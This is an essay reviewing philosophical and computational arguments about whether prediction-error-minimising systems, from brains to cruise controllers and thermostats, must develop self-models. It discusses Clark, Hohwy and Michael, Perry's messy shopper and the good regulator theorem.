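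Clark and colleagues locate these states at the middle levels of the brain's hierarchy, where they re-code raw stimulation but do not yet settle what is out there. The philosopher François Kammerer reports in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences* that they modify Schwarz's idea by having the processing reach high certainty but stop short of 100%, because full certainty would block further revision. Under Bayes' rule, a proposition with probability 1 keeps it whatever evidence arrives. At 99.99% the odds are 9,999 to 1, and evidence 10,000 times likelier if the proposition is false brings them to about even. Once confidence passes a threshold, however, the agent as a whole reports complete certainty.

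A sophisticated agent can then notice that being very certain of these states doesn't settle how the world is. For example, it can be sure of the redness but unsure about the wall. Experience now seems distinct from the physical world, and the agent represents its mid-level inferences as special and irreducible. In the 2019 talk, Clark suggests that a robot capable of this reasoning might invent a hard problem for itself. He accepts that perception, bodily feeling and the self in the model are real, but thinks qualia are not.

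*Consciousness as generative entanglement* (2019), also by Clark, adds predictions about our own reactions. In an example Clark takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people expect to coo over a baby, find themselves cooing, and conclude that the baby has a property, cuteness, that made them coo.

A hierarchy can have confident middle levels without representing itself. But to distinguish experience from the world, an agent needs a self-model, because it has to represent how things seem to it separately from how they are. The agent is puzzled because it does not represent this seeming as its own inference. It therefore lacks an accurate model of itself as a predictor where one would help. In the baby example, people predict their own reactions well but still attribute part of the result to the baby, so an agent can predict well while misplacing the boundary between self and world.

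Kammerer doubts that certainty can explain why experience seems mysterious. In one case from the literature, fraternity members show a student a razor, blindfold him and touch his throat with an icicle. He screams in pain, then realises that he felt only cold, so people do sometimes revise judgments about their own experience. Near-certainty would allow for this, but we are also nearly certain that we have two hands, and hands don't seem mysterious. We are fully certain that 1 + 1 = 2, yet numbers don't seem present to us in the way that pain does. Clark and colleagues could answer that the puzzle arises only when certainty is combined with the sensory detail of the middle levels, which arithmetic lacks. Kammerer instead proposes that experience seems special because we have an intuition about how well we know it. If that is right, a predictor needs a richer self-model to be puzzled, one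 that represents both its own states and its access to them.

### Can a lean brain afford a self-model?

The simplest way to reconcile Clark's claims is to treat leanness as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation, penalises each extra parameter by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 3.5 for 1,000 observations. If a parameter for the agent's own habits raised the log probability of each observation by an average of 0.01, the total gain would be 10, and the parameter would be worth keeping. The gain is zero for the fielder but could be large for someone planning a year.

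Using a model also takes time and energy, so a brain might keep a self-model and use it only occasionally. Clark describes a computational model by Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi that usually acts on stored values and runs a mental simulation only when the information seems worth the effort. A person whose brain is organised like this could catch balls without thinking about themselves at all and still think about their own character when choosing a career.

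The demands of action might produce the certainty that *Bayesing Qualia* relies on. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark asks why we see one definite world if the brain works with probabilities. He proposes that the brain has to commit to one option because we can grasp a pen to write with it or to throw it, but not both at once. If the brain treats a perceptual state as settled in order to act, an agent that later represents that state may well describe it as certain.

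This reconciliation works better for the latent self than for qualia. Planners need to predict their own choices, but it is less clear why they would represent their own perceptual states. One reason is to check them. A shopper who thinks "this coat looks black, but the light is yellow" can take the coat to the window. Still, a chicken gathers information about depth by bobbing its head, presumably without representing how things look to it. The cost-benefit argument shows that self-modelling can be worthwhile in some lives, but gives no reason to expect it in every good predictor. Clark's own claim about the latent self applies only to models with enough depth.

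### Passive AI

In the 2019 talk, Clark complained that debates about machine intelligence concerned oddly passive systems, trained to solve problems without inhabiting a body or a world. Clark preferred a system that minimises expected prediction error in its embodied encounters with the world. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Clark and Friston co-authored, applies the criticism to generative AI. An organism's generative model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of action, whereas a generative AI system learns a passive model. Organisms can also test their models by intervening in the world, which the authors consider essential for genuine understanding.

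Their claim is about understanding, but it also bears on self-models. While a language model is trained to predict a fixed body of text, its predictions do not affect which words come next. It therefore cannot learn from the consequences of its own actions, and this training creates no direct pressure to develop even action-sensitive prediction. When people use the model, however, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. A model that runs a program and receives the error message is also receiving the result of its action. The contrast that Pezzulo and colleagues draw is therefore strongest for the first stage of training and weaker for AI agents, especially if developers train them on the outcomes of their actions. Such training usually relies on rewards, though, so these agents are not purely predictive systems.

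Clark is more open than Seth to machines with some kind of self. Clark thinks that an artificial system without interoception could still perceive and act, though it would lack an important dimension of human consciousness. *Bayesing Qualia* makes its argument without mentioning living tissue. A language model's talk of qualia would be poor evidence that it works as Clark and colleagues describe, because human writing is full of such talk and a system can learn to predict it without having any confident mid-level states to be puzzled about.

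## The argument that a good predictor must come to model itself

Clark's reasoning implies that a self-model is useful for some agents and pointless for others. Hohwy and Michael argue for the stronger claim that any system that keeps its prediction errors low for long enough, in a world as complicated as ours, will come to model itself, because it is one of the causes of its own input. If they are right, a good predictor that acts will develop a self-model even if nobody designed it to and it has no fragile body to protect.

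### The argument in five steps

1. A system that minimises its average prediction error over the long run has to model the hidden causes of its input.
2. The system's own body is one of those causes, as the blinking viewer shows.
3. The body's movements have deeper causes, such as fears, character traits and intentions, and a system that models these will predict its input better.
4. The system therefore comes to model a hierarchy of causes inside itself.
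5. Those inner causes are the self, so the system has a model of its self.

If the noise is Gaussian, estimates that depart from Bayes' rule produce larger errors in the long run. A system that keeps its average error as low as possible will therefore approximate Bayesian inference however it works inside, so its neurons don't need to represent the rules of probability.

Blinking is the simplest case of the body affecting the senses. Lights may rush past faster because the viewer has started to sprint, and a chair may creak because its owner has put on weight. Causes deeper in the body are harder to identify. People blink more when a sudden noise scares them, but also when a puff of air hits the eye. If fear and a puff are equally likely beforehand, and a bang accompanies fear nine times in ten but a puff only one time in ten, then hearing a bang makes fear nine times as likely as a puff.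 Hohwy and Michael apply the same reasoning to character. Someone who normally enjoys company but keeps leaving parties early might be growing introverted or depressed, or the parties might have got worse.

These causes work on different timescales. Reaching for something takes a second or two, studying for an exam takes days, and fastidiousness can last a lifetime. They also affect each other, so a daily desire for ice cream may weaken every January, when the wish to lose weight is strongest. Hohwy and Michael use this hierarchy to answer David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who looked inside himself for a self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain. They think Hume looked on too short a timescale, like someone who sees snow and falling leaves but says they have never seen a season.

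The model of the self also becomes one of these inner causes, because it affects what people do next. Someone who notices that they love classical music may move to Vienna and hear more of it. Treating the self as a set of real causes separates Hohwy and Michael from Dennett, who describes the self as an abstraction, the centre of the stories told about a living body. If the self consists of real causes, people can be wrong about whether they are kind.

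Hohwy and Michael consider whether an agent could get rid of errors about itself without learning anything. They imagine someone who keeps going to Schönberg concerts despite believing that they dislike atonal music. This person could move to Wyoming, where there may be no such concerts, and keep the belief. Hohwy and Michael reply that choosing Wyoming for this reason requires knowing that one goes to Schönberg concerts when one can. The reply works for a deliberate escape, but someone who moved to Wyoming for a job would get rid of the same prediction error and learn nothing.

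### Self-evidencing and the belief that I exist

Hohwy and Michael put the very general belief that I exist at the top of the hierarchy. They treat it as equivalent to the belief that I act to keep myself in certain states, since a body that stopped acting would eventually disperse. They call this link speculative, and it depends on the idea of self-evidencing.

A self-evidencing system gathers evidence for its own existence by staying in the states it expects to occupy. Hohwy explains in *Conscious self-evidencing* that the system's model of these states defines what kind of system it is. Suppose the temperature agent's model predicts readings with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. Leaving out constants, a reading of 20 has a surprise of ½ × 16² = 128, and a reading of 4 has a surprise of zero. When the agent walks away from the heat, its new readings support its model far better.

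The agent does this without representing that the model is about itself. On Hohwy's view, all self-organising systems are self-evidencing, so self-evidencing can't explain why only some of them have a belief about themselves. If maintaining itself is enough for a bacterium to believe that it exists, that belief is just a physical boundary described in the language of probability. If the belief is more than that, something besides self-evidencing has to produce it. Hohwy and Michael's five steps work without this belief.

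### From newborns to a brain that predicts its own thoughts

Friston (2017), in *Self-evidencing babies*, treats the sense of being a self as an inference to the best explanation. In a passage that *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes, he argues that a newborn only has to resolve uncertainty about what causes its sensations. The best explanation must distinguish the newborn from its environment, so the "first job of structure learning" is to separate the causes that are oneself from those that are not. Structure learning means working out which causes a model should contain, not estimating their current values. It compares a model that has separate causes for self and environment with one that doesn't, and selects the one with more evidence.

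It is unclear how this competition could begin. Woźniak (2024) points out in *How to grow a self* that a brain needs at least a rudimentary model of "me" as a possible cause before it can consider the hypothesis that I am making the lamp flicker. Woźniak suggests that this model could form before birth. A foetus moves at random, and each kick brings much the same pattern of touch and muscle sensation. The mother's movements also cause sensations, but these do not follow the foetus's motor commands. The brain could therefore separate the sensations that its motor activity predicts from the rest. If the brain stores and uses the result, it has a self-variable.

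Woźniak cites evidence that twins in the womb touch themselves, each other and the wall of the uterus differently, though action-sensitive prediction might be enough to explain this. Woźniak also thinks it highly plausible that evolution has given most animals with nervous systems a basic self/world distinction. If so, individual brains would not have to learn it by reducing prediction error.

Research on brain-like AI offers a way to extend the argument from the body to the brain's own algorithms. Suppose the brain learns to predict when its own concepts will become active, as well as what its senses will receive. A good model of streets will help it predict the thought of coffee when a café comes into view, but not when the thought arises because the person is tired or has decided to take a break. To predict the thought in those cases, the brain would need a model of what is going on inside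 itself, including how it directs its attention and makes decisions. A passive observer would not need such a model, because its concepts become active only in response to its input.

This brings the argument much closer to the fourth meaning, a model of oneself as a predictor, because the modelled processes include some that produce predictions and actions. But the system may not learn to model these processes even if doing so would reduce its error, and two brains with similar experience might learn different models of their own workings. The extension also assumes that the brain's failure to predict its own thoughts produces an error. That is plausible in a hierarchy where each level predicts the one below, but a system that checks its predictions only against its sensory input would gain less from modelling its own thoughts.

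Every predictive processing system estimates precision, or how reliable its errors are, but this alone does not give it a model of itself as a predictor, which is the fourth meaning. The estimate "errors are large in dim light" can be just about dim light. It becomes part of such a self-model only if the system attributes the poor predictions to itself.

### How much experience does the argument need?

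Hohwy and Michael's claim concerns the long run, which matters because the better model can depend on the amount of data. Suppose darkness fills one moment in 20, always because of a blink. A model that knows only this rate has an average surprise of about 0.2 per moment. A model that also registers the command to blink can bring the surprise close to zero, reducing the total by about 199 over 1,000 moments. By the approximation used earlier for Clark's trade-off, the penalty for the extra parameter is about 3.5, far less than the reduction. If blinks filled only one moment in 1,000, the reduction would be about 0.8 after 100 moments, against a penalty of 2.3, so the simpler model would be better until more data had arrived.

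A predictor can also separate two causes only if they don't always occur together. If every bang came with a puff of air, no amount of experience would separate fear from the puff. A cause that never changes may not need its own variable. The cat with a camera on its head always saw the park from the same height, so a predictor could build that height into its expectations about what parks look like. And a system with little capacity will do best to model the causes that account for the most error, which may all lie outside it. So the argument shows that an agent with enough data and capacity has a reason to model whatever varies in its body and affects its senses. It does not show that every embedded agent must model itself, or that it must model every part of itself that affects its input.

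Even then, the arithmetic supports only making predictions sensitive to action, because the result is the same whether or not the system represents the blinks as its own.

### The messy shopper

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he could not catch up, and he finally realised that he was the shopper. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, uses the story to distinguish two ways of representing oneself. At first, Perry believed that a certain shopper was making a mess, without realising that the shopper was him. Later he believed that he himself was making a mess, and that belief could make him blush and clean up.

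Even during the chase, Perry had a fairly good model of a hidden cause. He had correctly inferred that a shopper with a torn sack was walking around the store, without realising that he was that shopper. A predictor could likewise complete the first four of Hohwy and Michael's steps by modelling causes that are inside it without representing them as inside it. Hohwy and Michael conclude that the model infers "that it is itself a cause of changes to its sensory input", but their steps establish only that it infers a cause that is in fact itself.

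Minimising prediction error favours the hypothesis that the sugar Perry is following comes from *this* cart. A stranger could have left the same trail by always keeping to the far side of the counter and matching Perry's pace, but that hypothesis needs two shoppers who happen to move in step, and the complexity term in free energy penalises adding the second shopper. Perry must still connect "whoever is pushing this cart" to the system that moves his own hands before he will reach for the sack.

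Active inference offers a way to make the connection. When Perry's brain predicts that his own hand will reach for the sack, the prediction helps to move the hand, whereas a prediction about a stranger's hand has no such effect. Hohwy and Michael can therefore argue that a model of one's own tendencies is a self-representation because it feeds into the agent's next action. This is a good reply, and it fits Perry's view that a belief about oneself is special because of how it guides action. However, the link between predictions and muscles is part of how the agent is built, and reducing prediction error uses that link without explaining why it exists.

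### Can paying attention close the gap?

Wotton argues that any predictive agent capable of attention can represent itself as an agent. The argument begins with what Perry calls a self-notion. This is a store of information that arrives through channels that normally carry information only about the agent itself, such as the sense of where its limbs are. The information guides actions that normally affect only that agent, such as eating or scratching. Wotton suggests that all actions depend on simple movements of this kind, because tightening my biceps bends only my elbow. If so, every agent that acts to reduce its prediction errors has a self-notion.

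A self-notion can be wrong, since my face may feel flushed when I am not blushing, so agents will sometimes have prediction errors about themselves. On the standard theory in predictive processing, attention consists in increasing the influence of precise errors. An agent that can do this must sometimes do it with errors about itself. Wotton adds that an agent explicitly represents whatever it attends to, meaning that the information is physically present in the system, has a meaning there, and can be decoded by some mechanism. It follows that even a beetle with this kind of attention can explicitly represent itself as an agent.

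Wotton expects many readers to find this hard to accept, and leaves open which assumption to reject. We could accept that beetles represent themselves, or reject either the theory of attention or Perry's account of self-knowledge. Wotton suggests that perhaps only some animals with brains are predictive agents, which would keep the other assumptions but narrow the broad scope of predictive processing.

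There may also be a gap in Wotton's argument. It may show only that the beetle has a self-model of its body, not that it has a self-variable. The sense of limb position normally carries information about only one body, so its signals don't need to identify that body. Similarly, a display connected to one house's thermometer doesn't need to show which house a reading comes from, but a display connected to thermometers in several houses does. When a beetle attends to an error from its leg, it may explicitly represent that a leg is bent, while the fact that the leg is *its own* remains implicit in the wiring.

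Labels become useful when information about oneself arrives through a channel that also carries information about others, as the trail of sugar did. A mirror is such a channel for infants. Woźniak reports that between 6 and 12 months they treat their reflection as a potential playmate, though an odd one that copies everything they do. They later lose interest in it. Clear signs that they recognise themselves usually appear between 18 and 24 months. Woźniak attributes this recognition to the infant combining two models it already has, one of its own body as seen from within and one of other people as seen from outside.

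The infants who ignore the mirror are a counterexample to any simple claim that prediction error forces self-recognition, because they avoid the error without knowing whose reflection it was. Woźniak thinks this strategy eventually fails because nobody can avoid mirrors forever. That is true of most children today, but presumably many animals seldom see a clear reflection. Rhesus monkeys do not normally recognise themselves in mirrors but can learn to after long training, which suggests that self-recognition depends on the right experience as well as the ability to learn.

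A person may be able to recognise themselves in one way but not in another. Woźniak describes a 52-year-old man with a degenerative brain disease who could not point to parts of his own body when asked, though he could point to the same parts on the examiner. He could point to his own body parts when he looked in a mirror, and he could name any part that the examiner touched. Woźniak takes this as preliminary evidence that the brain has several self-models, which illness can damage separately.

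### Is there still someone looking at the model?

In all these cases the self is an object that the agent represents. Woźniak (2018), in *“I” and “Me”*, follows William James in calling the self as object the "Me" and the self as subject the "I", and classes Hohwy and Michael's account as a theory of the "Me".

Even a person's own thoughts can seem to belong to somebody else, as certain thoughts do for some people with schizophrenia. They can still say "I am the one who finds these thoughts alien", but they could in principle come to experience that judgment as alien too. Every "I" that someone picks out in this way becomes another object of thought, and so another part of "Me". Woźniak concludes that explaining why experience has a subject at all is a metaphysical problem, separate from explaining how the brain represents a self.

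This limit barely weakens the claim that predictors develop a self-variable, because a self-variable is supposed to be an object in the model. It matters more for felt selfhood. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) connects self-modelling to the basic experience of being a self. Such an account might explain why people experience some things as "me" and others as "not me", but on Woźniak's view it would not explain why there is anyone having the experience.

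### Why a self-model has to be incomplete

A self-model is part of the system it models, so a complete one would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. A finite system also can't track its own exact state, for the simpler reason that its self-model has fewer possible states than the whole system. If six of a machine's ten switches form its self-model, the machine has 1,024 possible states and the model has only 64, so each state of the model has to represent 16 states of the machine on average. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove a much more general result. They show that adding a component that observes, represents or controls the system can never produce a complete representation of the whole, and conclude that self-representation can at best be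 heuristic.

Some computer programs can print their own full source code, but this doesn't give them a complete model of themselves as they run, because source code is a fixed text and the state of a running program keeps changing. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes such programs as having two parts, a passive description and a part that reads it and acts on it. The program avoids the regress by using the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. With this design, every new function has to appear in both parts.

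Most uses of a self-model require very little detail, so incompleteness is not a serious objection. Suppose a builder's last ten jobs each took 50% longer than she predicted. She can add 50% to her next estimate without knowing anything about her neurons, though a simple correction rule could do the same. But if she also asks a colleague to make the important estimates because she knows hers are too low, she is representing herself as a source of predictions. That one rough fact about her forecasting is enough to give her a model of herself as a predictor, in the fourth sense.

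A system with only a partial model of itself also has to account for whatever it can't predict. It might represent much of its own processing as a single source of decisions whose workings are hidden. That could help explain why people feel that a choice simply came from them, and why they learn so little from that feeling about how they made it.

### Learning who one is from other people

If the self-model helps to shape the self, a person might form an arbitrary picture of their own character and then act it out. Hohwy and Michael answer that self-models become accurate largely through social life. Infants begin with a rough model of what agents are like, which they use to make sense of adults. By about 14 months, they copy the parts of an action that serve its goal and leave out the irrelevant ones. By about 18 months, if they see an adult try and fail to close a drawer, they tend to close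 it. By copying what they take adults to be doing, children become more like the agents in their model, so the model fits them better.

Adults also help shape a child's self-model. Hohwy and Michael cite evidence that people interpret boys' cries as anger more often than as sadness, which creates expectations that the boys then come to meet. Calling someone generous may similarly lead them to act generously. The process is circular, but it needs only some imprecise predictions about agents to start. Other people can also correct someone's self-model, since they have their own evidence about whether that person is generous or hot-tempered.

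This is a plausible account of human development, but it makes the argument less general. A solitary agent would still have Hohwy and Michael's reason to model its body and habits, but it would have nobody to imitate and nobody to contradict it. It would have to test its self-model by acting, as when someone who suspects their fear of heights is fading goes up a tall building to find out.

Social pressure can also make a false self-model predict well. Hohwy and Michael describe a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres could no longer share information in the normal way. Experimenters showed her right hemisphere an instruction to leave the room, and she got up. They then asked her left hemisphere, which had not received the instruction, what she was doing. She said she was going to get a soda, and she went and got one. Her account correctly predicted what she did next but was wrong about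 why she had stood up.

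## The view that error can be minimised with no self-model

Hohwy and Michael's argument concerns agents that gather plenty of data in a complicated world. A sceptic can instead consider machines so simple that an engineer can list everything inside them. If such a machine keeps its prediction error low and nothing inside it represents the machine itself, then minimising prediction error does not always require a self-model.

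### Cruise control as active inference

More than 90% of industrial controllers are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, according to *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019). A PID controller measures a quantity, subtracts it from a target, and responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Baltieri and Buckley derive this rule from free energy, using a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h.

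Write y for the measured speed, μ for the controller's estimate of the speed, μ′ for the rate at which the estimate expects speed to change, and η for the target. Leaving out constants and the terms for acceleration, free energy is

F = ½[π₁(y − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − η))²]

The first error is the gap between measurement and estimate, and π₁ is its precision. The second error, with precision π₂, measures how far the estimate departs from the controller's model, which holds that the speed always returns to the target at a rate set by α. Baltieri and Buckley set α to 100,000, so the controller in effect assumes that the car returns to 10 km/h almost at once. This is false, but it makes the second error so costly that the estimate settles at η whatever the speedometer reads. The first error is then y − η, and only action can reduce it. If opening the throttle (a) raises the speed, reducing free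 energy gives

rate of change of a = π₁(η − y)

The throttle keeps opening for as long as the car is too slow, which is the integral part of a PID controller. The errors in acceleration and in its rate of change supply the other two parts, and the strength of each part is the precision of its error.

Suppose the throttle setting equals the speed it would produce in still air, and each second the controller adds half the current error to it. A headwind slows a car cruising at 10 km/h to 6. The controller raises the throttle from 10 to 12, which brings the speed up to 8. The speed then rises to 9 and 9.5, approaching 10 as the throttle approaches 14. The controller has no variable for the wind. It would respond in the same way to a dragging brake that slowed the car by 4 km/h, even though the brake is part of the car.

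In a further simulation, Baltieri and Buckley let the controller adjust its own precisions according to the size of its errors. The cars then recovered from disturbances faster, though their speed varied more. The adjustment rule needs only the squared errors, so a machine can improve its own settings without representing them as its own.

The model can be badly wrong about the present, too. *PID Control* gives the controller a false belief about how quickly speeds settle. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a similar controller that pushes a block towards a target. This controller's model includes an imaginary spring that pulls the block to the target, but no information about the controller's own pushes. Its estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate, but the block still reaches the target.

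### Governors and light-seekers

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, apply the same method to the Watt governor, the pair of spinning balls that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. They treat the angle of the governor's arms, θ, as its observation and the angle at the desired speed, θ₀, as its expectation. The equation for action becomes

rate of change of engine speed = −(k/I) sin(θ₀) (θ − θ₀)

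where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. Engineers already use this equation for an engine near its equilibrium. The match is less remarkable than it looks, since Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision and the effect of action to produce it.

A light-seeking vehicle designed by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg works on a similar principle. Each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns left. If we say that the vehicle predicts equal readings from its sensors, the difference between the readings is its prediction error, and turning towards the light reduces it.

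The governor's equations contain an angle, a target and some constants, but nothing that stands for the governor itself. Its action matters only through its effect on the angle, and that effect only needs to have the right sign. The prediction stays at θ₀ throughout, so the governor, like the temperature agent, lacks even action-sensitive prediction. It does have a physical boundary, but Baltieri and colleagues point out that we could just as well call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

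McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, simulate a slightly more complex agent. It lives on a ring of cells, senses a chemical through a sensor with only two readings, and can try to move in either direction. It predicts where each move will take it, so its predictions are action-sensitive. It can represent its position relative to the chemical's source, but it has no separate variable to mark a change in that position as caused by its own action.

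Like Seth, Baltieri and colleagues deny that the governor has an explicit model. They think the generative model belongs to the scientist who describes the governor, and that looking for it in the governor itself is a category mistake. Similarly, physicists can calculate the force between two electrons from the distance between them, even though the electrons don't measure that distance. If Baltieri and colleagues are right, the governor is a poor counterexample to Hohwy and Michael, because it isn't minimising prediction error in the sense that interests them.

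A digital cruise controller is a better example of minimising error without a self-model, because it subtracts the measured speed from the target and stores a running total of the differences. Hohwy and Michael could reply that a target is not a prediction. But in active inference, the intended position of a reaching arm counts as a prediction. Anyone who denies that the controller's target is a prediction needs to explain how it differs from the arm's.

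### What the good regulator theorem proves

A theorem seems to threaten the sceptic's case by showing that these machines must contain models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the regulator and the system together determine an outcome. They called regulation successful when it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are.

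*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a LessWrong post, works through an example with three equally likely states and three actions. The letters below are the outcomes.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | A | B | C |
| Action 2 | C | A | B |
| Action 3 | B | A | A |

Suppose the regulator takes action 2 in state 2 and action 3 in state 3, but tosses a coin between actions 1 and 2 in state 1. The outcome is A five times in six and C otherwise, with an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes action 1 in state 1, the outcome is always A and the entropy is zero. The proof shows that whenever a regulator randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the likelier outcome lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never randomises in this way. It may still toss a coin between actions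 2 and 3 in state 2, because both give A, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given state, so its action is a function of the state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model and conclude that the brain must model its environment. But the function can be constant. If action 1 produced A in every state, the best regulator would always take action 1, and its behaviour would carry no information about the state. Conant and Ashby also define success as low entropy, so a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 °F would count as successful. The standard version of the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, though *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with partial knowledge.

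Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this notion of a model is far too permissive, because a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that people still cite the theorem in support of machine consciousness, and objects that a thermostat would satisfy it. Even if a regulator must model what it regulates, the theorem does not show that it must also model itself.

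The internal model principle, a related but more rigorous result from control theory, has the same limitation. In its classic form, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates it. For a steady headwind, the controller only needs to store a constant value, such as the extra 4 on the throttle. For gusts that rise and fall every ten seconds, it needs a component that oscillates with the same period. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind an abstract version, including one that its authors find hard to motivate. It also shows that their general definition of a model admits trivial cases, in which knowing the model's state tells us nothing about the rest of the system.

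*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) avoids many of these assumptions by measuring how much a regulator shortens the simplest description of the world's output. If the regulator shortens it by 30 bits, an explanation in which regulator and world share only 20 bits of information becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times less probable. This supports the idea that a regulator's success is evidence of knowledge, but that knowledge is still about the world.

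### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator in their framework, including those that can't fully observe their surroundings. An agent has internal states, a rule that gives its action in each state, and a rule that gives its next state when a sensor reading arrives. The environment has states and a rule that turns its present state and the agent's action into its next state and the agent's next sensor reading.

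The good set contains every pair of agent and environment states that counts as success. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the two systems never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. An observer can then attribute to the agent, in each of its states, the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state.

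Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set is any temperature between 19 and 25 °C. To apply the theorem, suppose each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and turns the heater on at 20 or below, turns it off at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. One regulating set pairs "on" with 20 to 23 and "off" with 21 to 24. From "on" at 23, the room warms to 24 and the heater goes off. From "off" at 21, it cools to 20 and the heater comes on. The thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 when the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 when it is off.

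Virgo and colleagues also require these beliefs to change as a reasoner's would, but they let an agent forget information so long as it never rules out a possibility that its evidence leaves open. Suppose the heater is on and the thermostat reads 22. A careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 22, while the belief attributed to the thermostat returns to a range from 20 to 23. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The proof is short because the regulating set and the belief map contain the same information in two forms.

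The model attributed to a system may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, however complicated its surroundings. A detective's beliefs change with every clue, and a model attributed to the detective would reflect something the detective knows. A thermostat has only two beliefs, so it is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

The model also depends on an observer. The largest regulating set for the same thermostat pairs "on" with 19 to 24 and "off" with 20 to 25, so a second observer could correctly attribute vaguer beliefs to it. Observers must also choose where the agent ends and what its goal is. Virgo and colleagues still think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. They describe their agents as having models rather than merely being models, but whether an agent has a model depends partly on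 how an observer interprets it.

The most important result for the self concerns agents that regulate themselves. Suppose the good set restricts only the agent's own states, as when an animal keeps its body temperature within limits. The regulating set still pairs each state of the animal with states of its surroundings, so the beliefs are about the surroundings, such as the weather. If we instead draw the boundary around the brain, as Buckley and colleagues do, the beliefs also cover the body, but only as another part of the environment, with nothing to mark it as the brain's own. Regulators may still have self-models, but the theorem shows that successful regulation, even of oneself, doesn't prove it.

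### The dark room

If all that matters is low prediction error, an agent would seem to have no need to regulate anything. It could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because it could predict almost everything that happened. People and animals don't live like this, and critics of predictive processing call this mismatch the dark room problem.

The usual reply to the dark room problem is that error depends on what the creature expects. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, credit Friston and colleagues with the idea that an agent's model predicts rewarding states, such as being fed. If a person's model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a whole day without food, such a day has a surprise of 9.2, compared with 0.01 for an event with a probability of 99%. People do expect to be hungry several times a day, but they also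 expect to eat soon afterwards, and in the dark room they can't. Only a creature that expects darkness and stillness, as a tapeworm presumably does, would stay there.

*A tale of two densities* describes the generative model as a control system that keeps an organism within the bounds typical of its kind. The model's expectations therefore reflect what kind of creature the organism is, which makes them look like a self-model. However, *What is value* shows that prior beliefs can replace cost functions, the formulas engineers use to specify which states a controller should avoid. An expectation of being fed might then be a goal expressed as a belief.

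McGregor and colleagues suggest a way to tell predictions from intentions. If someone's arm doesn't move left as they predicted, we expect them to revise the prediction, but if they intended to move it left, we expect them to push harder. They propose the word "expectance" to cover both. By this test, a creature's built-in expectations are closer to intentions, because it acts on the world when they fail and does not normally give them up.

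Such expectations are better called specifications. A blueprint specifies a house, but that doesn't give the house a model of itself. A circuit that keeps an animal at 37 °C would work the same way if engineers moved it into an incubator, where 37 °C would be the target for somebody else's body. The target also fails Thobani's test, since it guides behaviour but doesn't track how warm anything is. An estimate of the body's present temperature does both, so it is a better candidate for a self-model. But it could still be about the right body without identifying that body as one's own, like Perry's belief about the messy shopper before he realised he was that shopper.

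The reply therefore answers the dark-room objection to predictive processing without a self-model. But it relies on built-in expectations, like Seth's set-points. A purely predictive system would lack these, so if it could choose its own input, nothing would stop it from choosing the dark room.

### What changes as the task grows

Hohwy and Michael could accept this and reply that the machines succeed only because someone has arranged their circumstances. For example, opening the throttle always makes the car go faster. If opening it slowed the car, the controller's corrections would reduce the speed from 6 km/h to 4 and then to 1. Baltieri and Buckley note that active inference usually treats knowledge of what actions do as innate, built into reflexes by evolution. McGregor and colleagues object that a brain has to learn what its motor signals do. An agent that learns this must predict how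 its input will change when it acts, which is action-sensitive prediction.

The machines are also slow, because they can correct an error only after it occurs. Conant and Ashby call this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and they illustrate it with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat once the blood has cooled. But if someone blows icy air at the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. This anticipatory regulation, called allostasis, works better if it allows for the animal's own behaviour, since a cow that is about to run will soon be warm anyway.

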